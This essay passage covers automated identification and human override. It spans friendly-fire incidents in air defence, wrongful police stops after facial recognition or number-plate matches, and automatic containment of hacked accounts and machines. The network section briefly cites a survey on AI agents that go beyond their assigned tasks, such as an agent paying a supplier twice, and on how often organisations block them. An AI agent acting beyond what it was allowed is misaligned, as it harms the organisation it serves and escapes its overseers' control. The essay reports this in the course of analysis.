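A Navy investigation, described in Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found failures of both identification and override. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the screen had earlier shown an enemy missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. By then the order could not have saved the first jet, but the cruiser had also targeted a third. According to Mishra's *US Navy releases reports on operational mishaps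 involving USS Truman* (2025), the Navy also blamed too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people prepared to contradict a mistaken colleague.

Much less is known about the 2026 losses during the war with Iran. On 2 March three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by the American command for the Middle East, blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, according to the fuller copy of the statement that Iran Watch published under the same title (2026).

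Press reports then suggested that a fighter had shot down the F-15Es. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, cites unnamed sources who said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country. Janes, a defence publisher, calls that account uncorroborated and adds that Iranian pilots claim their own air raid caused the confusion. No official findings seem to have come out by early December, so it is not known what information or orders the pilot had, or how far away the F-15Es were.

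A day earlier, an Iranian jet-powered drone had got past the defences of Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers, according to the Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). Nobody has shown that this failure made the false alarm more likely, but people who had just heard about it would have had good reason to fire sooner.

On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and a crewless boat rescued its pilot. Two days later CENTCOM gave a preliminary assessment that another American aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake after Iran launched drones and missiles, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. Pavithran (2026) notes in *F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz in 'friendly fire' incident* that the command had not explained exactly what happened or confirmed that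 a missile hit the jet. An Iranian news agency first said that Iran had shot it down, then withdrew the report. An Iranian headquarters blamed another F-16, and a Revolutionary Guard spokesman later claimed, without offering evidence, that the Americans had hit their own jet on purpose. The Pentagon replaced "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

### Machine, crew and airspace

The failures behind the loss of Iran Air 655, the Tornado and flight 752 lay in different places.

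| Case | The machine's classification | The crew's reading of it | Control of the airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Height and civil code were correct, but the main screens left out height | A code from another aircraft, and a descent that never happened | Nobody told the airliner about the battle, and the ship had poor information on civil flights |
| Tornado | Took an aircraft for a missile | Accepted the label without waiting | Unchecked transponder, missing codes, and a route that ignored the batteries |
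| Flight 752 | Wrong bearings, because the crew hadn't realigned the radar | Took an airliner for a threat and fired without an order | Open airspace, and a message that never arrived |

After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions. That was sensible for Patriot, where operators had trusted a computer that was wrong. More operator control would not have saved Iran Air 655, because the computer on the *Vincennes* had the correct data and the crew relied on their own mistaken reports instead.

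Checking the label against the raw track covers both cases. Before firing, a second person reads out the height, speed and transponder reply from the display, and the commander holds fire if they don't fit the label. This would have taken a few seconds on the *Vincennes*. Crowe recommended something similar, that officers confirm any important report that arrives when the captain is about to fire.

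Poor airspace control contributed to all three. Airspace control is also the easiest of the three columns to improve, because planners can work on it days ahead.

### What can stand in for containment

Defenders cannot cordon off an attacking aircraft, so most substitutes for containment restrict harmless aircraft, which makes any aircraft that remains more likely to be hostile.

Closing the airspace is the most complete of these measures. It delays passengers by some hours and requires a state to admit that it expects an attack. Where a closure would last for months, as in the Gulf in the 1980s, governments can instead set heights and routes. Fogarty proposed telling Iran that American forces would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Crist rejected the message because the international civil aviation body was already dealing with such matters. The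 rule would also have been hard for short flights to meet, as air traffic control had assigned flight 655 a height of only 14,000 feet.

The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for friendly military aircraft returning home. These corridors have to stay secret or change often; otherwise an enemy will use them too. The RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry asked for friendly aircraft to have their transponders checked after every take-off.

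Warnings are easy to give but work only if the right pilot hears and understands them. Only a military pilot is likely to notice a fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft, the warning Rogers used, because airliners don't normally carry a receiver that detects it. Warnings can also be dangerous. In June 1988 a British Airways flight near Dubai obeyed an American frigate's order to turn and nearly hit another airliner.

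Escort by fighters comes closest to real containment. A fighter pilot can look at the aircraft, signal to its crew and stay beside it, and can still shoot it down later. Fogarty considered a visual check the only sure way to tell a civil aircraft from a hostile one, but the United States had too few aircraft in the region to provide it continuously, and none was near flight 655. Sending fighters also adds friendly aircraft to a confused sky. If the press reports from Kuwait are right, the pilot who fired there was flying a fighter, which could have been used for a visual check.

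The remaining option is to delay firing while a second sensor, such as another ship's radar, checks the aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot batteries in 2003 mostly lacked the links needed to share a picture of the airspace with other radars.

### What waiting costs

The cost of a delay depends on how fast the target is moving and how far away it is.

| Target | Illustrative speed | Distance covered in 30 seconds | Time to cover 20 miles |
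|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 100 knots | 0.8 miles | 12 minutes |
| Climbing airliner | 380 knots | 3.2 miles | 3 minutes |
| Low-flying cruise missile | 550 knots | 4.6 miles | 2 minutes |
| Fast missile | 2,000 knots | 17 miles | 36 seconds |

Suppose that firing at once stops a real attacker nine times in ten, that a 30-second check catches half of all wrong identifications and never rejects a correct one, and that losing the ship and shooting down a harmless aircraft are equally bad. With a slow target, waiting might cut the chance of stopping it from 90% to 80%. Checking is then better whenever the crew is less than about 83% sure that the target is hostile. With a fast missile, waiting might leave no chance of stopping it, and checking is better only below about 36%. These figures are invented, but under most reasonable alternatives the threshold would still be lower for the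 fast missile.

The *Vincennes* was somewhere between the two. Iranian aircraft had Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, so at 10 miles the ship was within reach of one. The aircraft would also soon be too close for Rogers to use his own missiles. But an F-14 dropping bombs would have had to come within two miles, which would have taken another 75 seconds at that speed. Waiting was risky, but taking a few seconds for someone to read out the height would have added very little risk.

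*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. It bases the figure partly on drivers taking back control from automated cars, who need at least three seconds to understand the situation and benefit little from having more than seven. Commanders could waive the rule, and defences against incoming munitions would be exempt.

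Five seconds would not have saved Iran Air 655, the Tornado or flight 752, because each crew that fired already had more time than that. The group says that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the Tornado and hitting it, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the Tornado's classification to its destruction. The inquiry's figure deserves the most weight because its investigators had witness statements from both Britain and the United States.

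The exemption is the harder problem. It makes sense for a mortar shell, but the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, so the error that the delay was meant to catch would have exempted the crew from the delay. An exemption would have to depend on something the computer can't easily get wrong, such as a speed that no aircraft in the area can reach.

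## Police stops that start from a face or number-plate match

Police officers, unlike an air defence crew, can usually walk up to the target and ask who he is. Most wrong matches are therefore easy to correct, and the worst wrongful arrests tend to happen when officers don't ask despite having time to.

Three tools produce these matches. *Live facial recognition* compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, and nearby officers may have a minute or two before a flagged person disappears into the crowd. *Retrospective facial recognition* searches stored photographs for a face from an investigation, such as one in a still from a shop's security camera, and detectives have days to check the result. *Number-plate readers* compare plates with lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. A match identifies the car but not its driver.

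### A street match, step by step

Suppose a camera outside a shopping centre matches a man in a grey coat to the custody photograph of a man wanted for assault. The following order makes sense because each step is milder than the next, and an officer can drop the matter at any step.

1. The officer reads why the man is on the watchlist and how old the photograph is. A warrant is a reason to arrest him, but some people are listed only because a court has restricted what they may do. The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes officers in Victoria questioning a man briefly and letting him go. His alert concerned court restrictions.
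2. She compares the camera's picture with the stored one before anyone approaches him.
3. She looks for a difference that rules him out. The software picked him because the two faces are alike, so seeing that they are alike adds little. A difference in height or apparent age counts for much more, and a new beard for almost nothing.
4. If nothing rules him out, two officers walk up to him where he can step out of the crowd. One speaks and the other watches his hands. They have no reason yet to touch him.
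5. They ask for his name and date of birth without mentioning the name on the list. "Are you Mr Pryce?" tells a wanted man which name to deny.
6. They check the answer against something other than his face, such as a driving licence or a fingerprint. A second face search would mostly repeat the first. Meanwhile the control room confirms that the warrant is still valid.
7. If he is somebody else, they explain why they stopped him and let him go. They also tell the other officers on the street, who may have received the same alert.

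In London in February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after a facial recognition system mistook him for his brother, who was on the watchlist. When he declined to give his fingerprints, officers threatened to arrest him, according to the law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that they held him for about 30 minutes although he had shown them identity documents. Brothers are hard to tell apart in pictures and may share a surname, but Thompson's first name and date of birth should have shown officers that he was not the man on the watchlist.

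### When force becomes justified

In England and Wales an officer may ask anyone to stop and talk, but has no general power to hold people while checking who they are. In *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), the High Court held that a policewoman committed a battery when she took a woman by the arm to question her without arresting her.

Force usually becomes lawful with an arrest. The officer needs a valid warrant or reasonable grounds to suspect the man of an offence, and may then use reasonable force if the man resists. That point normally comes at the sixth step above, when his name, date of birth or fingerprint matches a record that the control room has confirmed. Refusing to answer is weak evidence against him, because many innocent people refuse. Running away is stronger evidence, though people also run because they are carrying drugs or are afraid of the police.

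Danger can justify force at any step. If the man pulls a knife, the officers can defend themselves and the people around him, whoever he is. They need evidence of danger to point a gun at him, such as a visible weapon, a threat, or a credible report that he is armed now. A face match is evidence of his identity but doesn't show whether he is armed now.

### How often the cameras are wrong

The Metropolitan Police is the heaviest user of live facial recognition (LFR) in Britain. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025) summarises the force's last annual report, and *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) adds the number of alerts. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (Metropolitan Police, 2026) has one row for each deployment from 6 January to 16 October, and the table's 2026 totals are approximate sums of those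 rows. The table's last column comes from a trial by British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, described in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Biometric Update).

| | London, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | London, Jan to Oct 2026 | Rail stations, Feb to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | 295 | 18 |
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million | 4.65 million | Over 500,000 |
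| Alerts | 2,077 | 2,880 | 1 |
| False alerts | 10 | 17 | 1 |
| Arrests after an alert | 962 | 1,500 | 0 |
| False alerts per face | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| False alerts per alert | 0.5% | 0.6% | 100% |

The railway cameras had the lowest error rate per face scanned, but the only person they flagged was the wrong one, so their error rate per alert was 100%. Both rates count the same errors, but one divides them by the number of faces scanned and the other by the number of alerts. A passer-by who wants to know the chance of a mistaken alert needs the rate per face, while an officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, which depends on the share of people in the crowd who are on the watchlist.

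In 2026 the London cameras correctly flagged about one face in 1,600 and wrongly flagged about one in 270,000, so correct alerts outnumbered wrong ones by roughly 170 to one. If the police moved the same cameras to a place where only one passer-by in 500,000 was on the list, the software would still wrongly flag about one face in 270,000, and about two alerts in three would be wrong.

The force calculates its "false alert rate" per face scanned. On 3 August, on Cricklewood Broadway, the cameras scanned 3,500 faces and produced six alerts, one of them false. The force recorded a rate of 0.028%, but for the officers on the street, one alert in six was wrong.

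The size of a watchlist matters for the plan to share watchlists nationally, because each extra name is another chance to mistake a passer-by for someone on the list. In LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*, Ben Russell, the national police lead for facial recognition, said that police at a match between London and Manchester teams should be able to look for people wanted in Manchester. He would leave out people wanted in Devon and Cornwall. This is a sound approach, since adding a name is worthwhile only if that person might be there.

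The 2026 count of false alerts may be a little low. The police list about 50 alerts as true but "unconfirmed", and for about a dozen more the columns do not add up. Even if all of these were false, false alerts would still make up less than 3% of the total.

The record cannot include misses, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past without an alert at the 0.64 match threshold the police used all year.

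Even with errors this rare, officers have reason to ask questions before making an arrest. An alert in a London street is right far more often than the 63% that justified an arrest in the ferry-port table, but only about half of the 2026 alerts ended in an arrest, so being the right person is often no reason to be taken into custody. Asking is also quick. In the year to September 2025, officers spoke to six of the ten wrongly flagged people, each for under five minutes, and did not stop the other four. If officers let those four pass because they compared the pictures, the comparison caught 40% of the errors, close to the 44% that experts noticed in the teaching-video study.

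The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of those ten people were black. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on who walked past. If black people made up 40% of the faces scanned and the software was equally likely to misidentify anyone, eight or more of ten errors would fall on them only about 1% of the time. Their share would have to be close to half for the result to look like chance. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, since the software can only mistake a passer-by for somebody on it. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, tests by the National Physical Laboratory found the system balanced by ethnicity and gender at the settings the force uses.

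### Days to check, and still the wrong man

A search of stored images looks safer than a live match because officers don't have to act before the person leaves. According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2023), South Wales Police found that such searches cut the time to identify a suspect from about 14 days to, typically, minutes. Detectives could use some of the time saved to check the result.

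Searches of custody photographs are more prone to error than checks against a watchlist. Suppose that, at the setting a blurred security image requires, software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. Against a watchlist of 18,000, it would wrongly match about one person in 55. Against ten million custody photographs, it would return about ten strangers for every search, and the real culprit may not be in the collection.

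A stranger wrongly matched by face recognition software will also look like the suspect, so a detective who compares the pictures, or a witness who picks him out of a set of photographs, is likely to accept the match. Useful evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as where he was that day.

In February 2025, a woman complained that a delivery man had exposed himself to her in a Manhattan building. Detectives ran a grainy security image through facial recognition, which returned Trevis Williams as a possible match, and the woman picked him from a set of photographs. Police arrested him in April. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July. The New York Times reported the case that August.

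The detectives skipped the third step, which is to look for a difference that rules a person out. They had the woman's description and could have compared it with his height before showing her his face. They also did not check where his phone had been.

The Guardian reported that British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton in January 2026 on suspicion of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. Facial recognition software had matched him with security footage, but Choudhury said the man in it looked about ten years younger than him. He was in custody for nine hours, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Thames Valley Police said the officers based the arrest on their own visual assessment after the match. They did not check where he had been on the day of the burglary, which they could have asked him on the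 doorstep before deciding to arrest him.

These cases may be rare, but nobody can tell. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published its findings on stored-image searches in November 2026. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026), police run more than 300,000 of these searches a year, and investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. A match does not count as legal evidence of identification, but in a Home Office survey of 779 users of the Police National Database, roughly a third were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users answered, and people who take training seriously seem more likely to answer a survey, so the true figures could be worse.

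LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes inspectors as writing that some investigators did not know facial recognition results were "intelligence rather than evidence". The inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the software. But forces keep too few records for anyone to count the wrongful arrests. Only two forces had audited the required number of searches, and 22 sent an incomplete return or none.

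The inspection also shows how hard it is to keep a safer match threshold. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory found that the database's algorithm produced more false matches for some demographic groups at the threshold then in use. Police leaders raised the threshold, which cut both false matches and useful ones, then lowered it later the same month after officers complained. Accepting more false matches to get more useful ones can be reasonable if investigators reliably corroborate every match, but the inspectors found that they don't.

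### A misread plate

One night in March 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco patrol car misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's burgundy Lexus. The misread number belonged to a stolen grey truck. The officers in the patrol car could not read the plate in the dark, blurred photograph, so they radioed the number in. The dispatcher confirmed that the plate was stolen. Other officers then stopped Green, pointed guns at her, made her kneel and handcuffed her.

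Confirming the record could not have caught this mistake, because the record was accurate but was for a different vehicle, a truck. The officer who stopped her did not make the simplest check, which was to read the plate on her car. He could also have noticed that she was driving a Lexus saloon.

In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the stop and the force were reasonable. The court assumed that an unconfirmed plate reading does not by itself justify a stop. A database hit on a correctly read plate is better evidence, but it hardly shows that the driver is dangerous. The driver of a car listed as stolen may be a thief, a buyer who was cheated, or the owner, if police recovered the car without clearing the entry.

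### Rules in Britain, the European Union and the United States

British police use live facial recognition under general powers and their own policies, because Parliament has passed no law specific to it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to place the cameras. *AI and Policing*, on the legal blog Panopticon, treats the next ruling as the first in more than five years on public authorities' use of AI.

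On 21 April 2026, Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, upheld the live facial recognition policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, had challenged it. The question was whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The ruling does not establish that the policy is a good one or that officers follow it, and it gives little guidance on whether officers should have let Thompson go once he had shown his papers.

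In November 2026 the UK government announced plans for a law on police facial recognition and a regulator able to halt a force's deployments. The law would require deployments to be intelligence-led and proportionate, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The data protection regulator audited the Metropolitan Police and made 29 recommendations. The three urgent ones all concerned searches of stored images, but Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the force was also not refreshing its training on live facial recognition cameras or officially recording who had completed it.

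The European Union's AI Act is stricter on paper. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, police need approval from a court or an independent authority, and may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the system's output. A routine deployment on a London high street, with 18,000 people on the watchlist, would be unlikely to qualify for an exception.

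Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including the remote biometric systems that police may still use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, overrule its output and stop it. Nobody may act on a remote biometric identification match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

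If each checker independently catches 40% of wrong matches, two catch 64%, but a second who copies the first adds nothing, so the most important part of the rule is that the two people check separately. However, Article 14 lets EU or national law waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration and border control where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for this kind of system to 2 December 2027.

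American rules vary by department. New York's police policy treats a facial recognition match as a lead that does not establish probable cause for an arrest. Detectives in the Trevis Williams case could say they had complied, because a witness then picked him out. Detroit's rules are better because they require independent evidence. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, who is unrelated to Trevis and was also arrested after a false match, Detroit officers may not make an arrest based solely on a facial recognition result or on a photo line-up that directly follows from one. In the New York case, the need for independent evidence would have led detectives to check Trevis Williams's height or phone.

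### The dispute over live cameras

The police base their case on arrests. In its statement on the April ruling, the Metropolitan Police counted more than 2,100 since the start of 2024, with over 1,400 people charged or cautioned. One man arrested at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival had been wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. Patrols had evidently not found him, but nobody can say how many of the others would have been caught anyway.

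The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weaker. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned 470,000 faces between October 2025 and March 2026 and led to 173 arrests, with one false alert. Crime fell by 10.5%, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. But police chose Croydon partly because its crime rate was high, and unusually high rates tend to fall on their own. A comparison with similar town centres without cameras would be more convincing.

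Critics also object to the expense. The rail trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time, but no alert led to an arrest. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), the London Assembly member Zoë Garbett complains that the Metropolitan Police has not been open about what its deployments cost. Without those figures, nobody can compare the cameras with spending the same money on detectives. Garbett also says the deployments leave some Londoners overpoliced and under-protected.

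Some critics would object to the technology even if it never produced a false alert. Chris Jones of the charity Statewatch told LBC he was entirely opposed to having it on the streets of a free society, and Big Brother Watch objects to screening crowds of people who are not suspected of anything. Their objection is about how much checking people should have to accept in public.

The police often cite the fact that nobody has been arrested on a false alert. This seems to be true of the live cameras, but it leaves out Thompson, whom officers held for half an hour and threatened but did not arrest. The deployment record has columns for arrests, other outcomes and no action, but not for how long innocent people were held.

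## Automatic containment in computer networks

In company networks, software often cuts off a computer or freezes an account within minutes and a person reviews the case afterwards, whereas a police officer still decides whether to approach someone a camera has flagged. The security firm Blackpoint Cyber sells an AI agent that locks intruders out of hijacked Microsoft 365 and Google accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* (2026), this takes less than two minutes on average and 21 seconds at best. Those figures come from Blackpoint, and the announcement doesn't include a rate of wrong lockouts.

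### Who is using the login

A correct password shows only that somebody knows it. Security staff know which account is in use, but have to work out whether its owner is using it. They rely mostly on behaviour, such as a login from a country the owner has never visited or a laptop that suddenly contacts dozens of others.

Sometimes an intruder acts through an account while its owner is also using it. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which an employee opened a malicious file. The file used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker's server, and that code ran under the employee's login. Asking the employee to verify their identity would not have stopped the attack, because they could have done so truthfully.

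AI agents add a similar difficulty, because an agent that pays a supplier twice does so with a real employee's or system's login. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a survey of 418 IT and security professionals about agents that go beyond their assigned tasks. Only 11% reported blocking such an agent automatically, while 38% leave the decision to a person and 24% only record the incident.

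### From a code to a shutdown

| Action | What a wrongly suspected owner loses | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone | Some seconds | The owner answers |
| Limit the session, by logging the account out everywhere or barring it from other machines | A few minutes, or nothing noticeable | The owner logs in again, or staff lift the limit |
| Isolate the machine | Everything on that computer that needs the network | Staff release it, or a timer does |
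| Disable the account | Email, files and access from any computer | An administrator who can still log in enables it again |
| Shut the service | Everybody's access, perhaps for hours | Staff restart and check the service |

The mildest action often doesn't address the problem, though it would otherwise be sensible to start there and escalate only if it fails. For example, asking for a login code may not stop an intruder who has tricked the account's owner into logging in through a fake page, because the intruder can take over the session after the owner enters the code. At QNET, the problem was on the machine, so the machine had to be disconnected from the network. Microsoft recommends combining isolation with limits on the user's account because either one alone leaves gaps.

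Microsoft has built several of these actions into its security software, Defender. Defender can block a suspicious account from reaching protected machines while leaving the account working, or it can disable the account. NIST lists disabling breached accounts under eradication, the clean-up that follows containment, but Defender may do it during the attack.

Even where containment is automatic, NIST recommends that incident handlers be able to select and perform it manually. An organisation's policy should name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. If an outside company does the monitoring, the contract should specify which services that company may shut off on its own. A customer of a firm like Blackpoint needs this clause before the first lockout, because the firm's staff may freeze an account without knowing that its owner is running payroll that afternoon.

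### One laptop at ten o'clock

Suppose software flags a laptop in an accounts department at 10:00, and a reviewer needs half an hour to find out whether an intruder is using it.

| Time | If the reviewer goes first | If the software isolates first |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The software flags the laptop | The software flags the laptop |
| 10:02 | The laptop stays online | The laptop loses its network connection |
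| 10:12 | An intruder, if there is one, reaches a second machine | An intruder has nowhere to go |
| 10:30 | The reviewer dismisses the alert, or finds two or more infected machines | The reviewer releases the laptop, or finds one infected machine |
| 11:00 | | An innocent owner has caught up, having lost an hour of work |

The speeds of both the intruder and the software are realistic. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, found that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first system to another, and 27 seconds at the fastest. At QNET, Defender took 102 seconds after detecting the attack to choose isolation and another 26 to take the machine off the network. The fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's data would have reached another system by then. Microsoft picked this case to advertise the feature, so it is evidence of what the software can do and not of how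 it usually performs.

Let p be the probability that the laptop has an intruder. Say that cleaning up after an intruder who spreads takes 400 hours of work, that half of intruders spread within the half-hour review, and that one in twenty spreads within two minutes. (With an average of 29 minutes, half is probably too low, since a few slow intruders pull an average up.) The expected losses in hours are:

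- Review first: 0.5 × 400 × p = 200p
- Isolate first: 1 × (1 − p) + 0.05 × 400 × p = 1 + 19p

The expected losses from isolating the laptop and from waiting are equal when p is 1/181, or about 0.6%. Above that, the software should isolate the laptop without asking anyone, because a mistaken isolation loses one hour and a late one loses 400.

Microsoft sets a much higher bar, isolating machines automatically only where its detectors have a precision of at least 99%, meaning that at most one containment in a hundred is a mistake. Part of the reason must be that the half-hour review would be impractical at a cut-off of 0.6%. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each alert clears 16 in a working day, so 181 alerts would take more than two weeks, and most of the laptops would be off the network meanwhile. Employees would demand that somebody turn the software off long before the reviewer finished.

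The value of the machine matters too. If a wrong isolation costs c hours, the cut-off becomes c/(c + 180):

| Machine | Loss from a wrong isolation | Isolate first if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 1 hour | 0.6% |
| File server that 300 people use | 300 hours | 63% |
| Medication records on a hospital ward | As bad as 20,000 hours | 99.1% |

A detector with 99% precision is good enough to contain the laptop and the file server automatically. That precision falls just short for equipment on the ward, so a person should decide whether to contain that equipment.

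### Where acting first is wrong

Hospitals and industrial control systems are the clearest exceptions to automatic containment, because people may be harmed while a machine is offline. A nurse may be unable to see what a patient has already been given, and the operator of a chemical plant may lose sight of the pressure in a tank. *IR-4 Incident Handling*, part of NIST's catalogue of security controls, tells organisations to consider whether automatically disabling a system conflicts with their need to keep operating.

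Some ordinary servers are nearly as awkward to isolate. Every login in a Windows network goes through a *domain controller*, so intruders seek it out, and isolating one locks everybody out. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes Microsoft's compromise of blocking only some of the traffic to and from such a machine, depending on its role. In May 2026, Microsoft began to preview automatic isolation of whole machines, but only for workstations.

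Responders can also lose the accounts they need. Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, a security training body, built a test network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder working through several of them. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the administrator's, and nobody could get into the network.

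Enriquez argues that an attacker could provoke lockouts on purpose. The result comes from one small laboratory network and might have been different with better settings, but 99% precision offers no protection here. The alerts that set off the lockouts were largely correct, because somebody was misusing the accounts, and the harm came from how the software responded to them. An intruder who can provoke lockouts has an easy way to shut out the defenders, and perhaps to stop a company working without writing any malware.

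Enriquez also saw confusion in a real incident in spring 2025. An employee typed a password into a fake website, and Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several machines. The company's analysts didn't know Defender had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for signs of an intruder spreading through the network and called in the security leadership.

Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. It generally advises companies to leave the feature on and exempt particular users or machines where necessary. That is right for most companies, because without the feature, an intruder at a firm with no night staff would have until morning to act.

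### The McAfee update of April 2010

Software that contains threats can make the same mistake on thousands of machines at once. On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released update 5958 to its virus definitions, the descriptions its software uses to recognise malicious files. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the American government's computer emergency team, warned that on one version of Windows XP the software was mistaking a valid system file, svchost.exe, for malicious code.

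Windows uses that file to run many of its background services. When McAfee's software quarantined it, computers began restarting repeatedly, The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) reported. Several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries, and police and fire departments in Kentucky also had trouble, according to Prince's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (2010). Early estimates in Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* started at 30,000 affected computers.

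Quarantining one file is normally a mild and reversible step, but it was so damaging here because the affected computers also lost their network connection. Many companies distributed McAfee's updates from a central console. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* notes that the console seems to have spread the bad update faster but could not undo it, because it could no longer reach the machines. McAfee soon had a corrected update, but somebody still had to get it onto the offline computers.

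Microsoft made a similar mistake in 2026, with a much milder result. Criminals had obtained certificates from DigiCert, whose digital certificates let a computer check where software comes from, and had used some to sign malware. On 30 April, Microsoft added a rule to Defender to catch these certificates. The rule was too broad, so Defender also flagged two of DigiCert's *root certificates* as a trojan and removed them from some computers. Trust in DigiCert's other certificates rests on these root certificates. The computers were still online, so they could receive a later update that, according to iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026), restored the certificates.

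People did some of the worst damage in that case. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that organisations which believed the alert went as far as rebuilding whole systems. A human override would not have helped them, since their staff took more drastic action than the software did.

Accounts can also be wrongly blocked in bulk. In April 2025 Microsoft found that it had been storing some login tokens by mistake, and cancelled them as a precaution. This set off false alerts that people's passwords had leaked, and Microsoft's login service, Entra, blocked accounts at many organisations. Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes how its author, an administrator, lost access on a Saturday morning, found the cause in the audit log, and got back in by resetting his own password.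 The reset page was useful because it let the real owner regain access without anyone else being at work.

### Safeguards

NIST suggests deciding how long a containment measure should last. Its examples include an emergency fix that staff must remove within hours and a temporary one that lasts up to two weeks. Microsoft's automatic isolation expires after a set period, and staff can end it sooner. The period has to be longer than the slowest review. If nobody works on Saturdays, a four-hour limit that starts on Friday night frees the intruder before anyone has looked, so the software should phone whoever is on call an hour before the limit expires.

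**Exempt systems.** Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exempt accounts, network addresses and groups of machines, and how to require approval for automatic actions on a group. Microsoft advises against exemptions because they weaken protection, and a long list would leave intruders many openings. A hospital could keep the list short by exempting only the machines on its wards and leaving office laptops on full automation. It would then need someone available at all hours to answer alerts from the exempt machines.

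**Emergency accounts.** Two administrator accounts should be exempt from every automatic rule so that someone can undo a mass lockout. Because these are the accounts an intruder would most like to have, nobody should use them for daily work, their passwords should be kept in a safe, and any login with one should set off an alarm. Staff should test them a few times a year to check that they still work and their passwords haven't expired.

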